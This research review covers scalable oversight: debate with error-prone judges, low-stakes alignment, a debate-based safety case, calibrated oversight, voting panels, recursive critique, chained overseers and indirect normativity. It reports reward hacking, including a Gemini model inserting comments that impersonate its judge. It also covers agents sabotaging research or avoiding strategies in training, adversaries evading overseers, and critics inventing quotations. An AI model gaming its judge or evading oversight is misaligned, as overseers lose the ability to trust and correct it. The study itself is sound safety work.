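So far the judge has always ruled consistently, but the number of mistakes grows if up to k verdicts differ from those it should have given. In the dam example with eight arguments, the judge might overlook the decisive one the first k times a debater mentions it. The debaters then have to try every argument k + 1 times to be sure. With k = 3 this takes 8 × 4/2 = 16 rounds instead of four, and alternating between "yes" and "no" produces eight mistakes instead of two. In general this strategy makes d(k + 1) mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that for such judges every strategy makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes.

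Ordinary online learning, where someone reveals an answer after every question, is much less sensitive to wrong verdicts than debate is. According to *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023), the best randomised learner makes k mistakes plus on the order of √(kd) + d more, where d is now the Littlestone dimension. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 verdicts are wrong and d is 5. Ignoring constant factors, the ordinary learner makes about 127 mistakes and the debaters make about 500. As the number of questions grows, the ordinary learner's error rate approaches the judge's 1%, while the debaters' may stay several times higher.

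Cooperating debaters can also limit the number of mistakes. Lechner and colleagues run 4k copies of the best strategy for a reliable judge, answer with the majority, and let one randomly chosen copy debate and learn from the verdict. At most k copies ever receive a wrong verdict. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those have seen only correct verdicts. The chosen copy is one of these k with probability at least 1/4. This can happen at most d times to each copy, or 4kd times in total, so the majority makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. This is a weak guarantee when k = 100 and d = 5, because it allows 8,000 mistakes in 10,000 answers.

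It also matters whether the wrong verdicts all point the same way. In another example, three of the four possible pairs of arguments lead the judge to the right answer, which is the same for every question. Debaters who choose arguments at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the run. But if the judge gives the wrong verdict in a random third of rounds, whatever the arguments, only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of all verdicts are right. The verdicts then carry no information, so half the debaters' answers are wrong. If the judge flipped a coin in those rounds instead, two-thirds of all verdicts would be right and the debaters could still learn from them.

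### Low stakes

A limit on the number of mistakes is useful if no single mistake matters much. Paul Christiano made this condition precise in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This definition rules out any AI system that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources.

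Let s be the most that one decision can cost, m the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is for the system's total result to fall short of an aligned system's by at most the order of

s × m × √T.

Suppose an AI system decides which leaks the council's crews repair first. A bad decision wastes at most $1,000 of water, and retraining takes effect after ten decisions. Leaving out a constant factor, the total shortfall is at most $1 million over 10,000 decisions, an average of $100 per decision. Over a million decisions it is at most $10 million, an average of $10. The water plan is a single decision (T = 1), and the most it could lose (s) might be $500 million, so the formula offers no protection.

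To argue that retraining can achieve this, Christiano splits the total shortfall into one piece per decision. Each piece is how much worse the system's decision is than an aligned system's, assuming aligned behaviour from then on. No piece can exceed s, and retraining corrects faults that persist. A proof exists for convex training problems, in which any local minimum is also a global one. Neural network training is not convex, but Christiano expects it to behave similarly. The argument also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision is. He chose the low-stakes case to separate finding a good measure from preventing rare disasters.

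A whole run can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano warns that things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people can't understand. If the measure of a good decision leaves out the river downstream, every repair could drain the river slightly without anyone recording a mistake.

### A safety case that relies on continued training

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They restrict it to conceptual and empirical questions and exclude value judgments, so it wouldn't cover the fairness of tariffs. Their argument has four main claims:

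1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best play available to them.
2. When they play that well, at most a small fraction of their answers are wrong.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that error rate.

The third claim addresses the risk that an agent behaves well in training and differently afterwards. Debates evaluate every action the agent takes in use, and developers keep retraining it with the same rewards. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps twelve hours and produces a research paper. A version of the model trained to check such papers then debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. The data centre is reset between runs.

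Continued training can't remove errors that the debates reward. If a fraction ε of answers remain wrong even at the end of training, the limit on the total shortfall becomes

s × m × √T + s × ε × T.

In the leak example with ε = 0.01, the second term adds $10 per decision however long the system runs, while the first falls to $1 per decision after 100 million decisions.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent uses every remaining error to do as much harm as possible. They argue that sabotage would still take more bad actions than the error rate allows in one run. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions, and a run has 1,000 actions. An error rate of 1% within each run allows only ten bad actions, so sabotage fails. But if the 1% is an average over 100 runs, it allows 1,000 bad actions in total, enough for sabotage to succeed in 20 of those runs. The safety case therefore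 needs a limit on errors within each run, and retraining has to be frequent enough to enforce it.

Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random errors to average out during training and worry mainly about systematic ones. The example with four pairs of arguments partly supports them, since the answer was still learnable with coin-flip errors but not with errors in one direction. They don't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques. One major gap is that nobody can yet guarantee that the debaters explore all high-reward strategies, because a model might deliberately avoid some so that training doesn't reinforce them. In high-stakes settings the third and fourth claims fail, since a single action may do the damage before any retraining. Buhl and colleagues suggest using debate to screen many candidate actions before the agent acts, but are far from confident that this would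 be enough.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system after developers have built it, while safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The debate sketch is a partial exception, because its third claim depends on training that continues while the agent is in use.

### Calibrated Collective Oversight

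Designers can guarantee a long-run rate of violations without knowing how the system learns, as long as someone can observe each violation. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose Calibrated Collective Oversight. An agent scores each candidate action for usefulness. Several overseers also score the actions, and an action's penalty is the total difference between their scores for it and their scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system takes the action that maximizes usefulness − λ × penalty, where λ sets the level of caution.

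After each action the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adjusts its caution:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α).

Here α is the target rate of violations and η is the step size. A violation raises λ and a harmless action lowers it. Above some level λ̄, the system always chooses the safe default, which by assumption causes no loss. So λ can never rise more than one step above λ̄. Since λ rises by η times the total loss in excess of the target, this also limits the total loss. After n actions, the average loss is at most

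α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting level. With α = 0.05, η = 0.1, λ₀ = 0 and λ̄ = 1, the limit is 0.16 after 100 actions, 0.061 after 1,000 and 0.051 after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an opponent chooses.

Overman and Bayati measured the rate of unacceptable code changes on 300 programming tasks and of avoidable ethical violations in runs of 100 actions in a text-based game:

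| Target rate | Measured, programming | Measured, game |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | Not tested |
| 5% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| 15% | 14.0% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 17.0% | Not tested |
| 25% | 21.0% | Not tested |

The rates slightly above target don't contradict the guarantee, because it allows extra losses early in a run. It also allows violations to occur at any point. With the example settings, up to 61 of the first 1,000 actions could be violations, and any of them could be the approval of an unsafe dam. Overman and Bayati therefore consider the method less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

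The guarantee also depends on observing the losses. If each loss takes up to 50 actions to observe, the limit after 1,000 actions rises from 0.061 to 0.111. The effect of this delay fades as the run continues, but the effect of a consistent observation error doesn't. If the observer understates the average loss by 0.03, the true long-run rate can be 0.08 when the target is 0.05. The council could observe burst pipes and overspending, but for the fairness of the tariffs it has only the reviewer's current verdict. On fairness, the method would therefore control how often the system goes against that verdict, and the gap between that verdict and the final one would be an observation error of unknown size.

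## Measured results: more rounds and longer chains of overseers

On questions with known answers, researchers can measure how often another round of argument changes a verdict and whether the change is towards the correct answer. In most experiments, the first exchange changes a noticeable share of verdicts and later exchanges change few. Some verdicts stop changing while they are still wrong.

### The first critique and the rebuttals after it

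In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong language model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The same model then acted as a critic that agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so the critic had no private evidence.

The judge read either the solution and the critic's opening statement alone, or those plus further speeches from both sides. Debate helped on three of the five pairs of models. On those three, the judge reached the same verdict with the short and long versions in 94% to 99% of cases, and was about equally accurate with both. If the council stopped after the first critique on 1,000 such questions, it could expect 10 to 60 verdicts to differ from the ones it would have reached after the rebuttals, with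 no measurable loss of accuracy.

Debate on these three pairs raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the proposer, on a scale that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. The gain came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions. On the other two pairs, debate had no effect at either length. The critics there were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. In one pair, 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed included such checking when there was no critic, compared with 16% to 31% when there was one.

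*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests extra rounds during training. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker judge, which they never updated, accepted its solution. When the judge saw only the solution, its verdicts became steadily less accurate while the rewards kept rising. The model learned, for example, to insert comments impersonating the judge, and it was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. When a critic also argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak instead of declining.

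In preliminary runs, letting the model reply to the critic didn't improve results further. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critique helped this judge, and adding the reply helped it further. With both, the weakened judge led to almost as many correct solutions as the ordinary judge did with a critique alone. The number of rounds after which a verdict stops improving therefore depends on the judge, so the council can't take that number from an experiment with a different judge.

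Longer arguments can also make verdicts worse. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they stop a critic from explaining a subtle error in full. Even with limits, critics facing the weakened judge often invented quotations, and the model answered them in capital letters. The extra round improved the judge's accuracy even though the arguments were often poor.

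### Judges who already lean one way

Knowing that an AI system is usually right gives a reviewer a reason to believe it from the start. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this with 192 people who knew that the AI model was right most of the time. Each person answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer and a probability, questioned the model, and then answered again.

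The participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. The model's first answers were right 75% of the time, so the participants would have done better by adopting them. On average, they moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, though they moved further when it was right. Someone who began with 50% confidence in the model's answer would typically have ended at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

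Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers, which the model had also written. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer and did better on the questions where that answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. In a second study, participants could check an AI's answers by searching online, and afterwards they were more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones. So a judge's growing confidence is weak evidence that a verdict is right.

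Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People may have talked longer about questions they found hard, so this doesn't prove that longer conversations did harm.

Debate can correct judges who start out wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded what judges believed before and after reading a debate about a little-known scientific or technological development. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. With a single AI adviser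 that argued for one side, it barely changed, going from 51% to 49%.

Adding a round of discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy. Small groups read a debate and then discussed it, and their accuracy went from 63% to 62%. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, but only 28% of judgments were made with that much confidence.

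After reading the debates, some AI judges became less accurate and others more. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The same kind of debate can therefore help one judge and mislead another, and an average over many judges would hide this.

### Panels that agree on wrong answers

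Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, followed a panel of seven language models from seven providers that judged whether computer programs were correct. In the first vote, no model saw the others' answers. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts with short excerpts of their reasoning, and voted again. The figures cover the 291 programs on which all seven models gave a readable verdict every time:

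| Round | Individual verdicts that changed | Unanimous panels | Correct majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | – | 39.5% | 91.8% |
| 1 | 11.8% | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 99.3% | 92.4% |

The share of changes fell by a factor of 16 and then by a factor of 7, so the panel had almost certainly settled. But the changes corrected the majority on only two programs. In the first vote, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one model disagreed on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, and all seven models agreed on each of them. Checking split votes would therefore have found two-thirds of the errors at the start and none at the end.

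On a slightly larger set of programs, 96% of the changes in round 1 went towards the majority of the other six models. But just asking each model to take a second careful look on its own produced about 80% of the increase in unanimity. The experiment probably understates the trouble with hard cases. Shu had to drop 309 of the original 600 programs because some model's response was unreadable, and those programs had caused much more disagreement in the first vote.

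Other experiments examined whether individual changes led to right or wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model judged answers and then debated. When the copies disagreed at first, wrong peers persuaded the correct copy in 35% to 40% of cases. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares debating panels with a single reference model on three sets of questions. When their answers differed, the panel was right 54%, 50% and 30% of the time. Changing the reference model altered this pattern, so these figures don't isolate the effect of debate.

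The make-up of the panel matters too. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all seven were copies of one model, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, and those with a wrong answer switched to the right one 8.6% of the time. In mixed-model panels, minority judges with the right answer gave it up 11% of the time, and those with a wrong answer switched to the right one 28% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58% to 64% and slightly lowered that of the single-model panels.

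Questions of opinion can't be checked this way. In Qian's committee debates, models changed their answer in only 4% to 5% of turns, and nobody could tell which changes were improvements.

### Critiques of critiques

People can add levels of review instead of lengthening a debate. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 annotators on exam questions. Two people answered a question, and a first-level critic read both answers and gave a verdict. A second-level critic then read the answers and two first-level critiques, and a third-level critic also read two second-level critiques.

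On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the first answers to 83%, 91% and 94% over the three levels of critique. On English reading, it rose from 49% to 58%, 61% and 67%. Each level added less than the one before in mathematics, but in reading the third level added 6 points after the second had added 3. Someone who had seen the reading results for only the first two levels would have expected little from a third.

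Some of the improvement came from extra effort rather than from the added levels of critique. A third-level critique takes about as much effort as seven separate answers, and a majority vote among seven answers was right on 86% of the mathematics questions. Compared with that vote, the three levels of critique gained about 8 points rather than 28.

The results were less consistent when people reviewed answers and critiques written by AI models. In three of four tests, accuracy at the third level was one to three questions out of 64 lower than at the second, and in the fourth it was five questions higher. With so few questions, these differences can't show whether the third level helps.

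Wen and colleagues also had AI models do all the reviewing. This table shows how often one of them, Gemma 2 9B, gave the right answer at each level, depending on the two answers it received from the level before:

| Answers received | First critique | Second critique | Third critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 90% | 93% |
| One right, one wrong | 42% | 47% | 51% |
| Both wrong | 14% | 5% | 3% |

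At higher levels, the model changed right answers less often, but it also corrected fewer questions on which both answers were wrong. If the first critique misses a mistake in both copies, a second or third critique will rarely correct it. Qwen2.5 14B, another model in the experiment, almost never recovered from two wrong answers at any level. Both models are small and old by current standards, and a stronger critic might recover more often.

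### Rules for stopping a debate

Several systems try to save computation by stopping a debate once it has settled. The stopping rule in Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, works on a whole batch of tasks. After each round it estimates how the number of correct judges varies from task to task, and it ends the debate when this distribution hardly changes between rounds.

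The distribution can stay stable while verdicts change. Suppose seven judges assess two tasks, and the number of correct judges goes from two to six on the first task and from six to two on the second. The distribution is unchanged, but the majority has reversed on both tasks. The rule as defined counts *correct* judges, so someone without an answer key would need a substitute for that count.

Hu and colleagues also prove that debate improves on the first majority vote, and report such improvements in experiments. The proof assumes that at least one judge starts with a correct understanding of the task, and that the judges' answers are independent once their understanding is fixed. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that independence can fail when judges copy one another. In Shu's panel, almost every change followed the majority, which makes independence doubtful there. Choi and colleagues start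 from different assumptions, and their martingale analysis predicts no average gain.

*Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) uses a simpler rule for debates in which the agents still disagree. If the judge ranks the same answer first after rounds 1 and 2, the debate ends with that answer. The paper's hypothesis is that such a match indicates both a stable judge and correct reasoning. In Shu's experiment, verdicts were nearly as stable when the panel was wrong about a program as when it was right, so checking for a match would have detected few of the errors.

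*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) presents a rule that stops a debate when a judge finds the agents' positions close enough. The rule is meant to save computation, and the paper states that it does not improve an answer by itself. The paper also notes that agents agree on easy questions in the first round but may still disagree on hard ones after five. The council therefore shouldn't use the number of rounds that routine questions need to estimate how long the water plan will take.

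None of these stopping rules is sound, because each looks for a small change or for agreement without knowing anything that limits later changes.

### How success multiplies along a chain

In all of these experiments the judge stays the same, however long the argument lasts. In nested oversight the judge changes at every step, because each model that passes becomes the overseer of a stronger one. Engels and colleagues treat every such step as a game between an overseer and an adversary that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess. If the overseer's rating is O and the adversary's is A, the overseer wins with probability

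p = 1/(1 + 10^((A − O)/400)).

When ratings are equal, the overseer wins with probability 0.5. An overseer 400 points ahead wins with probability 0.909, and one 800 points ahead wins with probability 0.990.

These ratings describe skill in one particular game. To relate them to a model's general ability, g, Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, and fit a curve with two plateaus:

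- below some level g₁, skill in the game stays at a minimum E₁, because the model can't play properly
- between g₁ and g₂, skill rises in a straight line, E₁ + α(g − g₁)
- above g₂, skill stays at a maximum E₂, because extra ability no longer helps.

Overseers and adversaries have separate curves, so the slope α can differ between the two roles. In a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy, the measured ratings followed the predicted shape, with some deviations among the weaker models.

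A chain with n links divides the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final adversary into n equal steps. Its probability of success is the product of the overseers' chances of winning, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose the final adversary is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, but the two have equal ratings in the oversight game. In the paper's terms, the general gap is 800 and the domain gap is 0. Both slopes are 1, so each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in the game, as overseer or adversary. With a single step, oversight succeeds with probability 0.5. With two steps, the first adversary is 400 points weaker than the final one in general ability, and so also in the game. The first overseer beats it with probability 0.909. The first adversary then becomes the second overseer. It is 400 points better at overseeing than the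 first overseer, and so 400 points ahead of the final adversary, which it also beats with probability 0.909. The chain succeeds with probability 0.909² = 0.83.

With n links, the adversary's rating minus the overseer's is −800 + 800/n at every link, which gives:

| Links | Success at each link | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.975 | 0.883 |
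| 8 | 0.983 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.35 |

Five links are best, narrowly ahead of four. Shorter steps make each link safer, but the overseer's chance of winning at any link can't exceed 0.990, because even an adversary no more capable than its overseer wins about 1% of the time. Beyond five links, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of shorter steps. Engels and colleagues show that when overseers have a large advantage, the best number of links approaches the general gap times ln(10)/400, which is 4.6 here.

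Adding steps to the chain can lower the chance of success. If the general gap and the domain gap are both 400, an overseer and an adversary of the same general ability are evenly matched. A single step then succeeds with probability 0.09, while two steps, each with a 0.24 probability of success, both succeed with probability 0.24² = 0.06.

### Estimates for real models

Engels and colleagues measured the ratings of language models in four oversight games, fitted lines to the results, and used those lines to calculate the best chain of overseers for each game. At a general gap of 400 points, the estimated probability of success is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

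Debate's estimate is far higher than the others mainly because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates. The estimate is only 1.7 points above guessing, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other three games. As the gap grows, the estimate for debate levels off near 50%, because a single step with a guessing judge always has a 50% chance of success.

The measurements behind the estimate are more encouraging. On three of four question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly better at misleading them. On the fourth, general ability made little difference for judges or debaters.

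A developer who repeats the process with each new generation of models also has to multiply the success probabilities of the runs. With the best chain in the worked example, the probability that every run succeeds is 0.883 after one run, 0.54 after five, and below one half after six. A success rate of 88% per run is therefore low if a single failure means a permanent loss of control.

### What a successful first link leaves open

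The first link's probability of success is an upper limit on the whole chain's, but the chain's could be as low as zero. In the worked example with five links, the first link succeeds with probability 0.975 and the whole chain with probability 0.88. If skill at overseeing plateaus at the first overseer's level while skill at evading keeps rising, the first link still succeeds with probability 0.975, but the next four succeed with probabilities 0.94, 0.86, 0.72 and 0.50. The chain's probability of success then falls to 0.28, and no test of the first link could reveal the drop. The published estimates for the four games assume that neither side reaches a plateau.

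Measured results can also differ between neighbouring links. Two of the model pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested could form a chain in which Qwen3-4B judges Qwen3.5-35B, which judges Qwen3.5-122B. On programming problems, debate made no difference at the first link and raised the judge's score by 7 to 14 points at the second, depending on the instructions. Extrapolating from the first link would have underestimated the benefit of debate at the second, though in another chain it could overestimate it.

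Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the links are independent. If each of the five links has a 0.975 chance of success within the chain, dependence between them matters fairly little, because the chain's chance of success ranges only from 0.88, if no two links ever fail together, to 0.975, if they always do. Dependence matters much more if one overseer's weaknesses pass to the next and raise the failure rate itself. If the rate doubled at each link, from 2.5% at the first to 39% at the fifth, the chain would succeed with probability 0.41. Engels and colleagues tested each step separately with ready-made models, so they couldn't observe this kind of inheritance. They note that dependence could make errors either accumulate or shrink. Repeated training of reward models provides some evidence that errors can persist from round to round, but it doesn't give a rate for chains of overseers.

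The adversaries in these games were ordinary models instructed to play that role. A model that had learned to evade oversight during training might behave quite differently. In the Google DeepMind experiment, training for reward overrode an instruction to give wrong answers, and the Gemini model's accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. The researchers call this a relatively mild test and leave learned misbehaviour to future work.

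The ratings are now old, because Engels and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which developers have since replaced several times. Current models could lie beyond the range over which the researchers fitted their lines, and there the slopes may have changed or one side may have reached its plateau. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly measure which style of answer people prefer.

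The 2026 debate experiments update parts of this, but each tests only one link. Elasky and colleagues had weaker judges assess newer models but didn't train anything on the verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* went further by using the judge's verdicts to train a stronger model, but the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite throughout. Testing a second link would require using the trained Gemini model to judge an even stronger one.

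## Acting while the final verdict is unknown, and when that stops action

An AI system that is supposed to follow the final verdict has to act long before anyone reaches it. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, defined a goal for such a system using a program that simulates a person with practically unlimited computing power. The simulated person can think for as long as they like and build any tools they need, then output a number that rates the AI's conduct. The AI's goal is to maximize that number, although neither people nor the AI could ever run the program.

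Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats.

The hope is that an AI can reason about the program's output without running it. Anyone who reads the definition can infer that the simulated person would give a very low number to an AI that killed everyone, and a higher one to an AI that kept people safe and left their options open. Christiano hoped that an AI as clever as that reader would infer the same. In Arbital's version, the AI picks the action with the highest *expected* rating, so it needs only probabilities for the possible ratings.

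### A chain of delegates

Christiano later saw two weaknesses in the 2012 definition. An AI might be able to gain power without being able to reason about such an abstract program, and a simulated person in a strange environment might reach conclusions that real people wouldn't. The version he and his colleagues set out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* therefore relies on people who could actually exist:

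1. The AI considers many possible futures and honestly answers a person's questions about what happens to people in them over the next day.
2. The person picks the future person they would most like to hand the decision to, called H₁. This is usually themselves tomorrow, safe and fed.
3. The AI predicts whom H₁ would pick in turn, called H₂, and continues in this way for a long time.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like most.

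Each person judges only what happens to the next delegate. The council's reviewer can judge whether tomorrow's reviewer has had lunch and can still think clearly, without being able to judge what a reservoir will mean for people in 2200. After enough steps, the delegates may understand the distant future well enough to judge it.

Small errors could add up along the chain. If each daily handover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, the chain has a 69% chance of lasting ten years and a 3% chance of lasting a hundred. *Eliciting latent knowledge* treats this kind of risk as essentially inevitable, because even without AI, what people do today shapes who they will be tomorrow.

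Real delegates are also open to manipulation. In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement, and five years later a person who saw it decides to devote their life to making paperclips. That person would tell the AI that all is well. The proposed defence is for the AI to compare many possible future versions of the person, who saw different advertisements but whom the person today would trust equally. Nearly all of them would dislike the paperclip plan, so the AI should give little weight to the one who likes it.

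An unusual version of a person is sometimes the sane one. If most kinds of air slowly drove people mad, most possible versions of a person would be mad, and the AI would need a separate reason to prefer the versions that had breathed normal air. *Eliciting latent knowledge* suggests favouring conditions close to the ones people are adapted to.

### QACI

Tamsin Leake, of the research group Orthogonal, proposes a version called QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval. It starts from a real interval in which someone receives a question and later writes an answer. A formula defines what that person would have written if the question had been different. By passing answers on as new questions, the person can in effect deliberate for much longer than the original interval. The result is a function that scores every possible action from 0 to 1.

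The AI outputs one action it expects to score highly, then halts. Leake expects that action to build and launch a better AI. The formula takes no input, so the AI can't change the true scores, only make better or worse guesses about them.

Calculating the scores exactly would mean simulating the history of the universe. Leake replies that people answer questions of this kind all the time. Without simulating anything, anyone can sensibly guess whether a friend in the room is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle. This shows that guesses are possible, but that guess is much easier than predicting the outcome of a long deliberation on tariffs.

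### Dai's doubts

Wei Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013) raises a problem of timing. An AI of the 2012 type seems to need superhuman power before it can solve the philosophical problems in its goal. Its builders could not safely test it on those problems, and it is unclear why it wouldn't cause a disaster before solving them. A commenter replied that the AI would have a reason to protect the definition of its goal even before it could evaluate that definition, much as an executor keeps a sealed will safe. Dai found it hard to see how anyone could get something so complicated right on the first try.

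In another exchange, Christiano asked Dai to imagine working for a superintelligent alien with very different values. Dai thought he would manage at first by gathering resources, leaving the alien in control of them, and avoiding anything it would find terrible. But if the alien made him much cleverer, he might come to trust his own model of its values and act on it even though it was slightly but disastrously wrong. Christiano answered that an assistant who foresaw this danger could explain it and choose the more cautious plan. He guessed that this caution would reduce efficiency by 1% or less. Dai remained sceptical of theoretical assurances about very powerful systems.

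Dai also doubted that an AI could predict delegates who live in unlikely futures. Christiano said that the delegates should closely resemble people who will really exist, and that the AI would reason about them only in very abstract terms. But he conceded that a delegate might discover an early mistake by the AI and keep quiet about it, because correcting it would mean that the delegate's own world never came about.

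*Eliciting latent knowledge* describes an AI that would keep people safe, gain influence on their behalf and wait for them to decide what they want. The AI would not have to predict the views of distant people in any detail. This approach works only if waiting is acceptable and the AI can tell which actions keep people's options open.

### One decision with four options

The council can't always wait. Suppose it now compares building the reservoir (A), repairing the old mains (B), relying on the pipeline (C) and doing nothing. The final verdict will give each option a score, and early bounds limit what the scores can be:

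| Option | Lowest possible final score | Highest possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| A: reservoir | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B: mains | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| C: pipeline | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The council can reject C immediately. C's score can't exceed 0.4, while doing nothing scores 0.5, so no later round can make it the best option. Any of the other three could still turn out best.

Different rules now lead to different choices:

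- *Worst case.* The council compares the lowest possible scores and does nothing, because 0.5 is higher than 0.45, 0.2 and 0.1.
- *Any option not ruled out.* The council may choose A, B or nothing.
- *Midpoints.* A has a midpoint of 0.55, B of 0.525 and C of 0.25, so the council builds the reservoir.
- *Largest regret.* The council asks how far each option could fall short of the best alternative. The answer is 0.4 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.4 for nothing, so A and nothing tie.

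These rules can disagree even when the council has the facts right. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that gives weight h to the highest possible score and 1 − h to the lowest, where h reflects the council's optimism. Under this rule, building the reservoir (A) is worth 0.2 + 0.7h, repairing the mains (B) is worth 0.45 + 0.15h and doing nothing is worth 0.5. The council does nothing if h is below 0.33, repairs the mains if h is between 0.33 and 0.45, and builds the reservoir if h is higher.

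The midpoint rule is also sensitive to small changes in the bounds. If another round lowered A's upper bound from 0.9 to 0.84, its midpoint would drop to 0.52 and the council would switch to B. An early bound doesn't make the middle of the interval more likely than the ends, so the council can't treat the midpoint as an expected value unless it has some reason to think the possible scores balance around it.

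Separate intervals can leave out useful information about how two options compare. Suppose a smaller reservoir's score has bounds of 0.15 and 0.85 but is always exactly 0.05 below the full reservoir's score. The two intervals overlap almost completely, yet the council can reject the smaller reservoir. It should therefore bound the difference between two options directly wherever it can.

### How caution leads to paralysis

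Call an agent paralysed if it keeps choosing the default only because the bounds on its other options are wide, when no bound shows those options to be worse. The argument that acting on early bounds leads to paralysis goes like this:

1. Every option except the default could turn out worse than the default.
2. The agent always picks the option with the highest lower bound.
3. The default is always available, and the agent knows its exact value.
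4. However long the agent waits, the bounds never narrow enough to change this.
5. The agent therefore never does anything except the default.

The first three premises rule out action today, and the fourth makes this permanent. In the four-option case, the worst-case rule leads the council to do nothing even though B could lose at most 0.05 and gain 0.1. The council would still do nothing if B's bounds were 0.499 and 1.

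The worry that bounds may be too wide to guide action resembles what philosophers call *cluelessness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* traces it to James Lenman, who argued that even ordinary acts can have enormous effects in the distant future, partly by changing which people come to exist. Small doubts about probabilities then matter a great deal. If an act might affect a billion people, an uncertainty of one in a million in that probability changes the expected number affected by 1,000.

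Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of case. In the first, the evidence is perfectly symmetrical. Picking up a pen with the left hand instead of the right might cause more typhoons over the next thousand years, or fewer, and Greaves argues that people may treat both possibilities as equally likely and ignore them. In the second, which she calls *complex* cluelessness, the evidence points in different directions and it is unclear how to weigh it. The reservoir is closer to the second kind, because it could encourage a town to grow, with good and bad effects that don't obviously cancel.

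Symmetry helps only an agent that uses probabilities. An agent that departs from its default only when it can't lose by doing so would never move a pen from one hand to the other.

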